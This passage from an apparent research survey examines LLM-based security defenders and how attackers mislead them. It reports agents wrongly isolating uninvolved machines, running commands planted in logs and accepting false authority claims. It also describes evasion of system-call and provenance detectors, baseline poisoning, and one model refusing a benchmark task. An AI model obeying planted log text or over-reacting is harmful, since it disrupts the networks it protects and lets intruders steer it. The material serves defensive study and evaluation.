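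Three other measures are more informative: the share of episodes in which the agent contains anything, the share in which it contains at least one wrong target, and the share of containment actions it takes after checking trusted evidence about the target. The tested models were not trained on the point system, so the missing penalty does not explain their behavior.

In the revised results, the first four models contained something in 62.5 to 100 percent of their 40 episodes, and contained something wrongly in 45 to 82.5 percent. Only 37.5 to 54.2 percent of their containment actions came after the model had retrieved trusted evidence about the target. By 19 February 2026 Barnes had added four more models, which fill the lower half of this table:

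| Model | Episodes with any containment (of 40) | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes with any | Actions preceded by trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 72.2% |
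| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 26.7% |

Barnes singles out Sonnet 4.5 for its restraint because it contained something wrongly in only 45 percent of episodes and took its first containment action at step 10.6 on average, compared with step 4.1 for GPT-5.2. The lower rate of wrong containment comes mostly from 15 episodes in which it contained nothing, and much less from choosing targets well. The attacker reached the stage of sending data out in all 15. Sonnet 4.5 contained something wrongly in 72 percent of the 25 episodes where it did act, about as often as DeepSeek.

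Checking evidence first did not prevent mistakes either. Sonnet 4.6 checked trusted evidence before 72 percent of its containment actions, more than any other model, and still wrongly contained something in 37 of 40 episodes. A check counts if the agent retrieved trusted evidence that mentions the target, but a log entry can mention a machine without giving any reason to isolate it.

### How to read the OpenSec figures

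Barnes describes the wrong containments as action in episodes that the models "should have left alone", but every episode contains a real attack, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would shut down machines on a quiet network. In the February draft, the models averaged 1.15 to 1.40 wrong containment actions per episode and never took more than three. The usual failure was to stop the attacker but also take down something uninvolved in the attack. This is less alarming than an agent that isolates everything, but one wrong containment is enough for an attacker who wants a particular server offline.

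The attacker could also guess which target the defender would contain. GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the second machine in the scenario, the one the attacker moves to, and blocked harmless domains with names that suggested billing or human resources. All eight models opened with nearly the same sequence of queries, whatever the scenario. These patterns look regular enough to exploit, even though a language model may generally be harder to predict than a script.

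Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes are debatable. OpenSec counts isolating a machine the intruder has not yet reached as an error, although this is a reasonable precaution for a laptop, if not for a machine that runs the payroll. Barnes did not have human analysts work through the same episodes, so it is unclear how many wrong containments a competent person would have made.

Barnes suspects that the models learned standard response procedures from their training text and apply them before checking whether the evidence fits. Training that rewards helpfulness might make this worse, because it does not reward holding back. That is plausible, but the companies have published little about how they trained these models. Barnes also suggests that Anthropic's published principles, which put safety first, might explain Sonnet 4.5's caution. However, of the eight models in the table, Anthropic's two later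 ones made wrong containments in the most episodes, which counts against that explanation.

OpenSec's main limitation as evidence about misleading sequences is that every scenario contains injected text. Barnes ran no matching episodes without injections, so it is unclear how much of the over-reaction they caused. They probably did not cause all of it. Sonnet 4.5 put injected text into an action in 8 of 40 episodes (20 percent), but it contained something wrongly in 18. In at least ten episodes, it therefore picked a wrong target without copying one from an injection, although the injected text could still have made it more inclined to act. The scenarios also did not include permitted events arranged to frame an innocent machine. The results show that agents over-react during a real attack, and an attacker could try to exploit that with events alone, but OpenSec does not test whether this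 would work.

The exact percentages also depend on the set-up. The February draft reported wrong containment in 90 percent of DeepSeek's episodes and 72 percent of Sonnet 4.5's, compared with 65 and 45 percent in the revised results. Chance alone would rarely produce differences that large with 40 episodes per model. Barnes noticed during development that models contained less when the evidence carried no realistic information about its source. According to the leaderboard notes of OpenSec (2026), each response was limited to 600 tokens, roughly 450 words, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. An agent allowed to reason at greater length might choose containment less often.

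Barnes also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the point system. The trained model contained something in 75 percent of episodes and made a wrong containment in 70 percent, but it correctly contained fewer than half of the real targets. Barnes compares it with Sonnet 4.5, not with Qwen3-4B before training, so the effect of the training is uncertain. But the point system favours an agent that accepts the capped penalties and acts often. Barnes now proposes to reward agents for checking evidence before they act, and to penalise missed attacks once the agents have learned to choose targets correctly.

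### Newer agents and ordinary false alarms

The newest models in the OpenSec results date from February 2026, well before Claude Opus 5.5, which handled dependent reports accurately in Shao and colleagues' puzzles. In the table, the later Claude models contained more of the wrong targets than the earlier one did, so greater capability alone may not have solved the problem in newer models.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services tested an incident-response agent on 794 cases. They built the cases by replaying 129 patterns from real incidents in a controlled cloud environment. The agent recognised 97.1 percent of the real attacks. It dismissed 73.4 percent of the false alarms and accepted the rest, about one in four, as real. The benchmark tests the agent's verdicts and how well it investigates, but the agent has nothing to contain.

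Suppose, though, that an organisation connected such an agent to containment tools, and that 95 of every 100 alerts were false. The agent would contain about 5 real attacks and about 25 harmless events, so roughly five in six of its containments would be false, even though it missed almost no real attacks. Attackers can worsen that ratio by triggering more false alerts, which tools such as Stick could already do in 2001. They can also make each alert more convincing than the false alarms in SIR-Bench, which nobody had designed to deceive the agent.

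## Hiding an intrusion among permitted actions

An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has to make the attack look like ordinary work. Suppose the intruder has an administrator's password and wants the files on the backup server from the earlier example. The intruder can log in without breaking any access rule, then use tools already on the server to find and copy the files. The defender has no rule against any of these steps, even though the company forbids the theft.

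The intruder does best with steps that are almost as common on healthy servers as on compromised ones. Four independent steps with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise the backup server's probability of compromise from 1 percent to about 2 percent, compared with 86 percent in the earlier example.

Even fairly suspicious steps can escape notice if the intruder spreads them over several accounts. If a defender estimates the risk of each account separately and sees one event with a likelihood ratio of 5 on each of four accounts, it puts the risk for each account at about 5 percent. Spreading the steps over weeks has a similar effect on a defender that resets its estimates each day. The intruder can also supply an innocent explanation, for example by copying files during maintenance, when approved jobs are copying files too.

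The warning from CISA and its partners about built-in administration tools shows that real intruders work this way. The Hacker News' *Masters of Imitation* (2026) reports that 81 percent of attacks use no malware. That figure would also include an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and then behaves very oddly, so it doesn't measure how many intruders pass for administrators.

### Mimicry attacks on system-call monitors

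Researchers call this kind of imitation a mimicry attack. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied it in detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. They tested a detector called pH, which learns the runs of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use and counts runs that don't match. pH was also an early autonomous defender because it slowed a suspicious program down without waiting for an administrator, doubling the delay with each recent mismatch.

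Wagner and Soto defined two sets of system call sequences, those that the detector accepts as normal and those that achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker can escape detection if any sequence belongs to both. The second set is very large, because an attacker can pad an attack with calls that don't affect its result, and nearly every system call can serve as padding.

Wagner and Soto then trained pH on two days of normal downloads from a file-transfer server and tried to disguise a published attack on that server. pH detected the original attack, and padding alone could not hide it because it needed three calls that were not part of the server's normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto therefore dropped those calls and aimed for a hidden administrator account instead of direct control of the machine. A computer search found a version of this attack that caused no mismatches. So pH's record of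 normal behaviour restricted the attacker, but not enough to prevent serious harm.

The experiment covered one attack on one program, and Wagner and Soto never ran the disguised version against a protected machine. They checked its sequence of calls with a stricter detector related to pH, which accepted it. They thought this showed that the risk existed, but not how large it was. They advised designers to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and to monitor the details of each call as well as its type, since pH did not distinguish opening a harmless file from opening the password file.

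### Detectors that read process histories

Later detectors record much more context. They turn a machine's logs into a graph, usually called a provenance graph, that links processes, files and network connections by recorded events. The graph can show that a browser wrote a file, which later ran as a program and contacted an unfamiliar server. Hours may pass between these events, so a detector that looks at six calls at a time would not connect them.

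Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), tested five of these detectors on more than 100 attack graphs and evaded all five every time without changing the steps of the attacks. To save time and memory, each detector reduced the graph to a compact numerical summary and compared it with summaries of normal activity, so an attacker could make the summary look normal by surrounding the attack with enough ordinary activity. In one comparison, this took between 10,000 and 80,000 extra events, depending on the detector. Running three detectors together did not stop the attack.

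In most of these tests, the attacker could read the victim's logs. In a live demonstration, Goyal and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not and had to guess what normal browsing on the machine looked like. None of the demonstration's three detectors raised an alarm, but one ranked some of the attacker's harmless page visits among the 20 most unusual chains of events. The machine's normal activity consisted of visits to two websites, which is far simpler than activity on an office computer.

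Goyal and colleagues suggested judging individual processes and files instead of the whole graph, so that harmless activity elsewhere could not dilute the evidence. Many newer detectors do this, and indiscriminate padding works less well against them. But in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2026), Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban reduced the share of malicious items that four such detectors found by an average of 59 percentage points. The reduction was about 40 points when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The attacks mostly did not cause more false alarms.

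Training can make a detector harder to fool. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of the same name on altered copies of the same graphs, so that it learned to treat the copies alike. They then simulated attackers who add links between malicious and harmless items. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious items found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Under the heaviest manipulation, three other detectors fell from about 0.95 or higher to between 0.49 and 0.66, while MirGuard fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The simulated attacks were similar to the alterations MirGuard had trained on, so another kind of manipulation might do more damage. However, Sang and colleagues point out that an attacker would struggle to make such large changes on a real machine without leaving other traces.

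It is also unclear how much these detectors use the history they collect. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with a simple method that lists the program names and paths seen during training and flags anything new. On four public datasets, this method matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key measures. It would miss an intruder who uses only programs already on the machine, in their usual places, and so would a learned detector that succeeds mainly by noticing new names. On the dataset with the most complete and varied records, though, a more elaborate detector that Guerra and colleagues built clearly outperformed the other learned ones, so better records may make the history more useful.

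Attackers can also practise against a defender. In a master's thesis, *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a defender that had learned to protect a network in the CybORG simulator. The attacker could influence the defender only through its actions on the network. The defender did well against CybORG's scripted attackers, but the trained attacker reduced the defender's ability to protect the main server by more than 40 percent.

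The defender's policy was fixed while the attacker learned, which gave the attacker a considerable advantage. Few intruders could make that many attempts on a company's live network without somebody noticing. But if the company's defender is a commercial product, an attacker might get a copy and practise in private.

### What a longer view costs

A defender that reviews the last 30 days of events can connect steps that an intruder takes ten days apart, while one that reviews only the last seven days would miss the connection. However, the longer period also includes more unusual but harmless events.

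To put invented numbers on this, suppose a company has 1,000 healthy machines. Each has an unusual but innocent event once every ten days on average, at random times, and the defender suspects any machine with at least three such events in the period it examines. The Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events occur in a fixed period, gives these results:

| Period examined | Average innocent events per machine | Healthy machines under suspicion |
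|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | fewer than 1 |
| 7 days | 0.7 | about 34 |
| 30 days | 3 | about 577 |

The defender could require more events before it suspects a machine. With a 30-day view, it would have to require seven events to bring the number of healthy machines it suspects back to about 34. An intruder who adds three steps to the odd events a machine usually produces would then reach the threshold only about 35 percent of the time.

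A defender can do better by counting only connected events, since three steps by the same unfamiliar program are less likely to be a coincidence than three unrelated ones. But these links become less informative over time. Guerra and colleagues describe how long-running processes build up dense, noisy histories. A browser that has been open for weeks has handled so many files and network connections that almost anything it does can be linked to an earlier unusual event.

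Detectors that use expert-written rules face the same trade-off. According to Goyal and colleagues, an attacker can't evade these detectors just by adding harmless events, but they tend to raise so many false alarms that analysts leave real attacks uninvestigated. This happened in the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target.

The problem is worse on real networks because ordinary work keeps changing. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five process-history detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services, which cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. When harmless activity changed frequently, three of the detectors flagged more than 23 percent of harmless processes, files and connections. On a machine with 20,000 such items, that would mean more than 4,600 false flags.

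Much of the activity on these machines was new to the detectors. In a public dataset that researchers often use to test detectors, fewer than a fifth of the records were unknown for more than 96 percent of processes. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65 percent of processes, and about 20 percent had only unknown records. High scores on the public data, including MirGuard's, may therefore be weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a company.

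Xiao and colleagues also tested the detectors on two real attacks, one that stole information and one that used the victim's machines to mine cryptocurrency. They scored each detector on how well it ranked malicious items above harmless ones, where 50 percent is equivalent to guessing and 100 percent is a perfect ranking. The detectors averaged 57 percent on the theft and 61 percent on the mining, although the best detector scored above 90 percent on each. Some intruders were already present when the detector was introduced, in which case it may learn part of the attack as normal.

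Xiao and colleagues developed a method that reduced the false-positive rate from about 25 percent to about 10 percent and cut analysts' work by two thirds. That is a large improvement for a team that reviews alerts, but a defender that contained everything it flagged would still cause constant disruption. An autonomous defender therefore needs to investigate weak suspicions before it acts.

### How well agents investigate silent intrusions

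Language-model agents can carry out such an investigation themselves. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark, tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud machines. Each model received a frozen copy of a machine's disk and a security product's alerts, vulnerability scans and configuration checks. It had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage.

Between 30 and 40 percent of the attacker's actions triggered alerts. The others left only traces such as changed files and settings. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten machines. A model could earn up to three points on each detection checkpoint, for finding a problem, giving evidence for it and tracing it to its cause. A repair plan could earn up to two points. Three language models graded the answers, and their grades on a sample agreed closely with a human expert's.

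The agents usually found the problems flagged by alerts, but they struggled with the parts of the intrusion that raised no alerts. No model detected and repaired everything on any of the ten machines. Claude Opus 4.7 scored best overall, earning 79.0 percent of the available points for detection and 65.7 percent for planning. Those figures cover only nine machines, because the model refused to work on the tenth.

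Across all models, the average detection score was 75.4 percent for malicious files, processes and network addresses, which tend to set off alerts. It was 58.8 percent for persistence mechanisms, the changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart or cleanup. Many of these changes leave no running process or network traffic, so an agent has to search the whole disk for them, and the agents seldom did. The gap is only a rough measure of how much avoiding alerts helps an intruder, because on some machines the alerts also exposed the persistence mechanisms.

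The agents still did much better than the older method, a commercial scanner that compares files and settings with known patterns, which scored 2.1 percent on persistence. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 a general procedure drawn from their incident-response team's experience, its detection score for persistence rose from 68 to 88 percent. But the same procedure lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 percentage points on one machine, probably because the model stopped searching once it had covered the categories in the procedure. An intruder who knew a defender's procedure could try to use methods it doesn't cover.

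The detection score rose from 69.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 78.2 percent for Opus 4.6, but only to 79.0 percent for Opus 4.7. Newer models may find more, but the test did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or others released since.

An attacker who raises no alert would probably do better than these scores suggest, because alerts gave the agent a place to start on every SecRespond machine. A defender that investigates only after an alert would never look at a silently compromised machine, unless records from another channel, such as network traffic, gave it a reason to. A defender could routinely inspect every machine, but most of them would be healthy. SecRespond includes no healthy machines, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would mistake an administrator's scheduled task for an intruder's. Not all the silent traces were permitted events, so an intruder who kept to normal administration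 might be even harder to find.

An intruder may benefit from being only partly detected. Guerra and colleagues found that several process-history detectors raised an alert for an attack without identifying enough of the processes involved for an investigation. The agents in SecRespond planned repairs that were similarly incomplete. They often proposed stopping the malicious process or deleting the visible file, but left stolen credentials valid or missed a second way into the machine, and they rarely recommended checking that the repair had worked. A defender that carried out such a plan and closed the incident would leave the intruder with access.

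The agents in SecRespond only wrote plans, so the benchmark does not show what would happen after a defender acted. If malicious software reappeared on a live machine after the defender removed it, the defender would have strong evidence that something remained hidden. An intruder who waited a few weeks before using the remaining access would give the defender no such evidence.

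## False context in the text that language-model defenders read

An intruder can also try to disguise a theft as routine work by writing a false explanation for it. On the backup server from the earlier examples, the intruder could describe the new scheduled task as an approved copy to a new supplier. A detector that only counts events would ignore this description, but a language model reads it with the rest of the record and may accept it as fact.

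### How an attacker's words reach the model

Outsiders with no account on the network can write text into its logs through the browser name they send, the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can carry both an attack and the text meant to excuse it. The defender's own logging then passes both to the model. An intruder already on a machine can write text in more places, such as file names and task descriptions.

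Error messages are an especially reliable route for an attacker's text, because programs usually record the input that caused an error so that staff can find the fault. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, built a tool that sends faulty requests to a web application, with chosen text in every field it can safely change. The tool made 120 requests to a test social network, and the text appeared in 29 telemetry records. It didn't need privileged access or knowledge of what the application logs. Some organisations also start an agent's investigation when a user files a support ticket, so an attacker who can file one writes the first text the agent reads.

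Attackers misled log readers long before language models. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes log injection, in which an attacker's input contains line breaks so that part of it looks like a separate entry. Strict formatting prevents this forgery, but an attacker's text can still mislead a language model while staying inside its own field.

One remedy is to remove outsiders' text from the record before the model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues built a similar filter, which replaces text with placeholders. It first runs their attack tool with a harmless marker to find the fields that outsiders can fill. It then replaces whatever appears in those fields, using the same placeholder for the same content. Staff can still read the original log. None of their attacks worked on agents protected by the filter, and the agents could still diagnose faults.

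Those agents repair software, though, and software faults seldom depend on what a visitor typed. In security work, the visitor's text is often the evidence. Many attempts to break into a database consist of database commands typed into a web address. With placeholders, a defender could still see that someone tried one username on forty machines, but it could not see that a web address contained an attack. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in digital forensics, where the suspect often wrote most of the material and the examiner must read it closely.

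Removing planted text can discard the best evidence of an attack in the log. Innocent visitors hardly ever address instructions to a security model, so an entry containing one should have a very high likelihood ratio in favour of an attack.

### Commands, false claims and misleading true records

Attackers can mislead a model with three kinds of material. A command tells the model what to do, for example to mark an entry as harmless. A false claim gives it a wrong fact, such as that an administrator approved the task, and is the only kind that checking the facts can expose. A misleading true record describes something that happened but supports a false conclusion. The four events on the backup server are an example if an attacker staged them to get the server isolated.

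Breitinger and colleagues separate commands from false claims by their effect on the reader. They group misleading true records with false claims, such as a real receipt that a suspect plants to build a false alibi. They also show that one sentence can belong to both categories. A human examiner would treat the statement that a file "has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a model might treat it as an order to skip the file. The text alone therefore doesn't always show which countermeasure a defender needs.

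Software that looks for injected commands is of little use against false claims. Breitinger and colleagues note that one detector, DataSentinel, by design raises no alert when the text contains no instruction. But false claims don't always mislead a model. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

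Whether false context misleads a model may depend largely on whether the model can check it. In one demonstration, Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk, with a note saying that they showed triceratopses and an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label. A forensic agent, asked whether the disk held any pictures classified as rhinos, answered no. Its tools returned every file as text, so it could not look at the photographs. It did mention the note in its answer, which would have given a careful examiner a reason to look. This was a single run, and the note combined a claim with a command, so it is unclear which of them misled the model.

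### Planted text in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang published a larger test in May 2026 using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as database break-ins and the use of stolen passwords. They added text to one attacker-controlled field in each of the 120 and left the other 80 unchanged. The model then had to classify the entry, summarise it, or recommend a response.

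They planted four classes of text:

- direct commands to disregard earlier instructions
- false authority, in which the text appears to come from a SOC administrator who has cleared the entry
- imitated structure, which looks like the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- disguised commands, written to resemble encoded data

They also compared four ways of presenting the logs. The plain version gave the model the fields as ordinary text. The labeled version marked each field and included a warning that the contents were untrusted. A third version added a keyword filter to the labels, and a fourth combined the labels with a short list of permitted answers.

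Direct commands never made the model classify an attack as harmless, though they did spoil up to 15 percent of summaries and 9 percent of recommendations. Disguised commands failed in every condition. The other two classes did much better, as these success rates show:

| Planted text and task | Plain | Labeled | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
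| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 attacks per condition, each of the main figures has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points. Averaged over all tasks and classes, the attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent with plain logs to 11.8 percent with fixed answers. But false authority succeeded more often against classification with fixed answers than with labels alone, perhaps because the model had already accepted the false authority before it chose an answer.

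Averaged over the four classes, planted text in plain logs spoiled 38 percent of summaries, compared with 21 percent of classifications and 21 percent of recommendations. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A classification failed only if the model called an attack benign, whereas a summary failed if it left out the attack, followed the planted text or ended with a harmless verdict. Omission still matters in a SOC where one agent summarizes the logs and another decides what to contain, because the second agent may get no information about the attack. A check only for wrong verdicts would miss such omissions. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels among the plain-log summaries that imitated structure spoiled, but the one example they print calls the entry benign, so the count may not be exact.

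The experiment tests commands and false claims, often mixed together. The false-authority text, for instance, contains a false claim that someone cleared the entry and an instruction to mark it benign. The experiment doesn't include records that are true but misleading.

Pandey and Bhujang also did not report how the model handled the same attacks with no planted text, so some of its failures could be ordinary mistakes. Disguised commands never fooled the model, which suggests that ordinary mistakes were rare, but a clumsy trick might have made the model more suspicious. Language-model agents can miss a lot. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of triaging 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack, and each missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack-related alerts.

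Results of this kind also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple simulator based on earlier published findings. It predicted that direct commands would hide 92 percent of attacks in the plain version, but in the real test they hid none. Pandey and Bhujang's own figures may predict the behavior of late-2026 models just as poorly.

Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, showed that text planted in ordinary forensic records could lead agents to hide a threat or blame a legitimate task. Across 800 trials of hiding a threat, the planted text succeeded at most 12 percent of the time when the analyst demanded a strict answer format, but up to 100 percent of the time when the request was looser.

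### Agents that can act on what they read

GPT-4o mini could only give opinions in these tests. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models as agents that could also run commands. The agents investigated faults in cloud systems by reading logs and error reports, and the test environment intercepted any command that would have changed something. Shah wrote 32 attack texts, many of which resembled a documented fix for the error in the log, and ran each five times, for 160 trials per model in each of three conditions: the agent was allowed to investigate and fix problems, told only to report, or strongly encouraged to carry out fixes.

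Shah separated two effects. Verbatim execution means that the first dangerous command an agent tried to run was exactly the planted one. Influence means that the agent tried any dangerous command, such as changing access rights, including one it had thought of itself. Ten harmless logs, run five times each, showed how often the agents did this with no attack present. The first three columns of figures below come from agents that could investigate and fix problems:

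| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran one on harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
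| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, so a test that checked only for obedience would have given it a perfect score. It also recognised the injection in 72 percent of trials. But it tried some other dangerous command in 19.4 percent of trials, and never did so on the harmless logs. The planted text seems to have changed its assessment of what the system needed.

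Opus 4.6, by contrast, ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on planted ones. Its 15.6 percent rate is therefore not evidence that the planted text influenced it, although it did run the planted command in 8.8 percent of trials. The comparison is rough for every model because Shah used harmless logs that described different incidents, rather than running the same log with and without the planted text.

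LogJack tests attackers' commands that are falsely presented as fixes prescribed by an official procedure. The false claim appears to matter a great deal, since GPT-4o refused one blatant command in all five trials but obeyed one presented as a standard procedure in all five. In OpenSec, Barnes also found that injected text suited to the context entered agents' actions in 15 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 7 percent for crude commands. Context also misled two commercial filters and an open-source one, which each caught at most one of Shah's 32 texts inside the logs but recognised the same texts outside them.

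Telling the agents only to report reduced verbatim execution to below 2 percent for every model except Llama. However, Shah counted commands, so these figures don't show whether the agents' reports recommended the false fix. Pandey and Bhujang's results for summaries suggest that some reports might have. An autonomous defender also can't rely on this remedy, because its purpose is to act.

Pasquini and colleagues tested false diagnoses more directly. They planted a plausible but wrong explanation of a fault, along with a repair that would weaken the system, such as going back to an older version with known flaws. Agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 chose the harmful repair in about 90 percent of 180 trials. The attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96 percent against GPT-4o. The agents often added accurate details of their own, such as the exact version of the server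 software, which made the false diagnosis more convincing to anyone who has to approve the repair.

Ten standard injected commands failed in every trial on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. The agents identified the text as malicious in about 54 percent of those trials and ignored it in about 43 percent. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that models in other settings also usually ignore failed injections. GPT-4o ignored 81.3 percent of the injections that reached it and failed, and explicitly refused 0.7 percent. The more robust GPT-5.4 refused 33.2 percent. An agent that ignores a planted command stays on task but doesn't report the attempt to manipulate it.

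Pasquini and colleagues tested their attack only on agents that maintain software, but they expect it to work on security agents, which read similar telemetry with similar tools. However, a security agent has more reason to treat log entries as possibly false, and might be more likely to do so.

### False clues without instructions

A false fact can do harm even without a command or recommended action. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave data-analysis agents tool results that looked plausible but were false. Across 118 tasks, the agents' success rate was 26 to 39 percentage points lower than with correct results. Running the tool again helped if only one result was false, but if the tool kept returning false results, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Similarly, a defender that rereads the same log to confirm a planted claim would see the same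 claim again and could accept it.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, September 2026) added false clues to security exercises in which an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable website and recover a secret string, called the flag. The researchers compared a clean version of each exercise with contaminated versions that each contained one extra clue, such as a notice pointing to a fake administrator's page or a wrong example of what a flag looks like. The vulnerability, its solution and the flag stayed the same. The clean version provides a baseline, which Pandey and Bhujang's experiment lacks.

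Some of the 14 clues are effectively commands, while others contain no instruction. A few are close to being true records that mislead, because the page they advertise exists but has nothing to do with the solution.

Six models recovered 41 percent of the flags in the clean exercises. Golinelli and colleagues then gave all 14 clues to three of the stronger models, and report results for the five exercises that the models solved most often. The most consistent effect was wasted effort. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (roughly 1,500 words), when a clean success usually took 10 to 30 turns in total. In one exercise that Gemma-4 31B normally solved in about 10 turns, a false error page added 39 turns, although the model still succeeded every time.

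Clues that led agents towards a false goal or a tempting dead end eliminated roughly half to two thirds of GPT-OSS 120B's clean successes, but almost none of Gemma's. GPT-5 also lost some, but the researchers tested it on only the five most damaging clues, so its results are not comparable with the others.

The models often followed false clues, but doing so did not always hurt their results. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited a decoy in 57 percent of contaminated runs, more than the other two models, yet it found the flag about as often when it did (87 percent) as when it didn't (85 percent). GPT-OSS found the flag in 28 percent of runs when it visited a decoy and 65 percent when it didn't. It also spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about 4 for the other models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding false clues than on abandoning them. For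 a defender, a slow recovery could be as bad as a wrong answer, because 14 steps on decoys would use up nearly a whole OpenSec episode.

In AgentLSD, the researchers chose the clues before each run, used the same ones for every model and never adjusted them to what an agent did. They also did not warn the agents that anyone might deceive them. A more adaptive attacker would probably do more damage, and a warning might reduce it. Each combination of model, exercise and clue had only five trials. There was also no control with harmless extra text, so some of the added effort may come from having more to read.

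Golinelli and colleagues caution that the effect sizes "should not be extrapolated directly" from these exercises to production systems, but they expect the mechanism to apply to any agent that relies on evidence an attacker can partly control. In their example, a forged log entry that marks an incident as resolved leads a defender to close it too early. However, the agents in their experiment acted as attackers, and none defended a network.

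Of the experiments with language models described so far, only those by Hu and colleagues set out to mislead models with true records alone, and they used social-media posts. Their results suggest that this takes skill. The full procedure of selecting, arranging and revising true fragments led the analysts to accept 77.0 percent of rumours about the Charlie Hebdo attack, compared with 26.8 percent for posts that one agent wrote from a single prompt. An attacker on a network would find such revision harder, because each new record requires another real action that the defender might notice.

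For 56 of the 84 combinations of model and news event, in at least half of all runs the analyst reported a confidence of 0.8 or more in its conclusions and then accepted the rumour. A rule that allowed a defender to act only when it reported high confidence would have let many of these errors through.

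## Misleading a defender that learns from past incidents

Many defenders learn from the incidents they handle, so an attacker can use one incident to influence how the defender handles the next. After an incident, the defender may adjust its baseline (its picture of normal activity), store a memory of the case, trust a source more or less, or write itself a new rule. These changes can be harmful even if every record involved is accurate. For example, if an intruder used a new copying job to steal data from the backup server, the defender might conclude that it should isolate any server that starts such a job. It would then take a server offline the next time an administrator set up a backup.

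### Shifting the baseline

Poisoning the baseline changes what the defender treats as normal, unlike imitating normal work. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, showed that a small amount of extra traffic can be enough. They studied a detector that learns the main patterns in how traffic volumes vary across a network's links and flags traffic that departs from them. Their simulated attacker controlled one of the network's 12 sites and planned to flood a particular route. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent extra traffic along that route to make its volume more variable, so the detector came to accept large swings there. The detector missed 4 percent of floods when trained on clean data, and 24 percent when the extra traffic averaged 10 percent of the usual volume.

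A patient attacker could do better by adding a little extra traffic at first and more each week, a method the researchers called Boiling Frog. Weekly increases of 5 percent over three weeks gave a 50 percent chance of evading detection. The detector removed anomalies from each week's data before it retrained, but this didn't stop the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains that the previous week's detector identified the anomalies, and it had already learned to accept some of the extra traffic.

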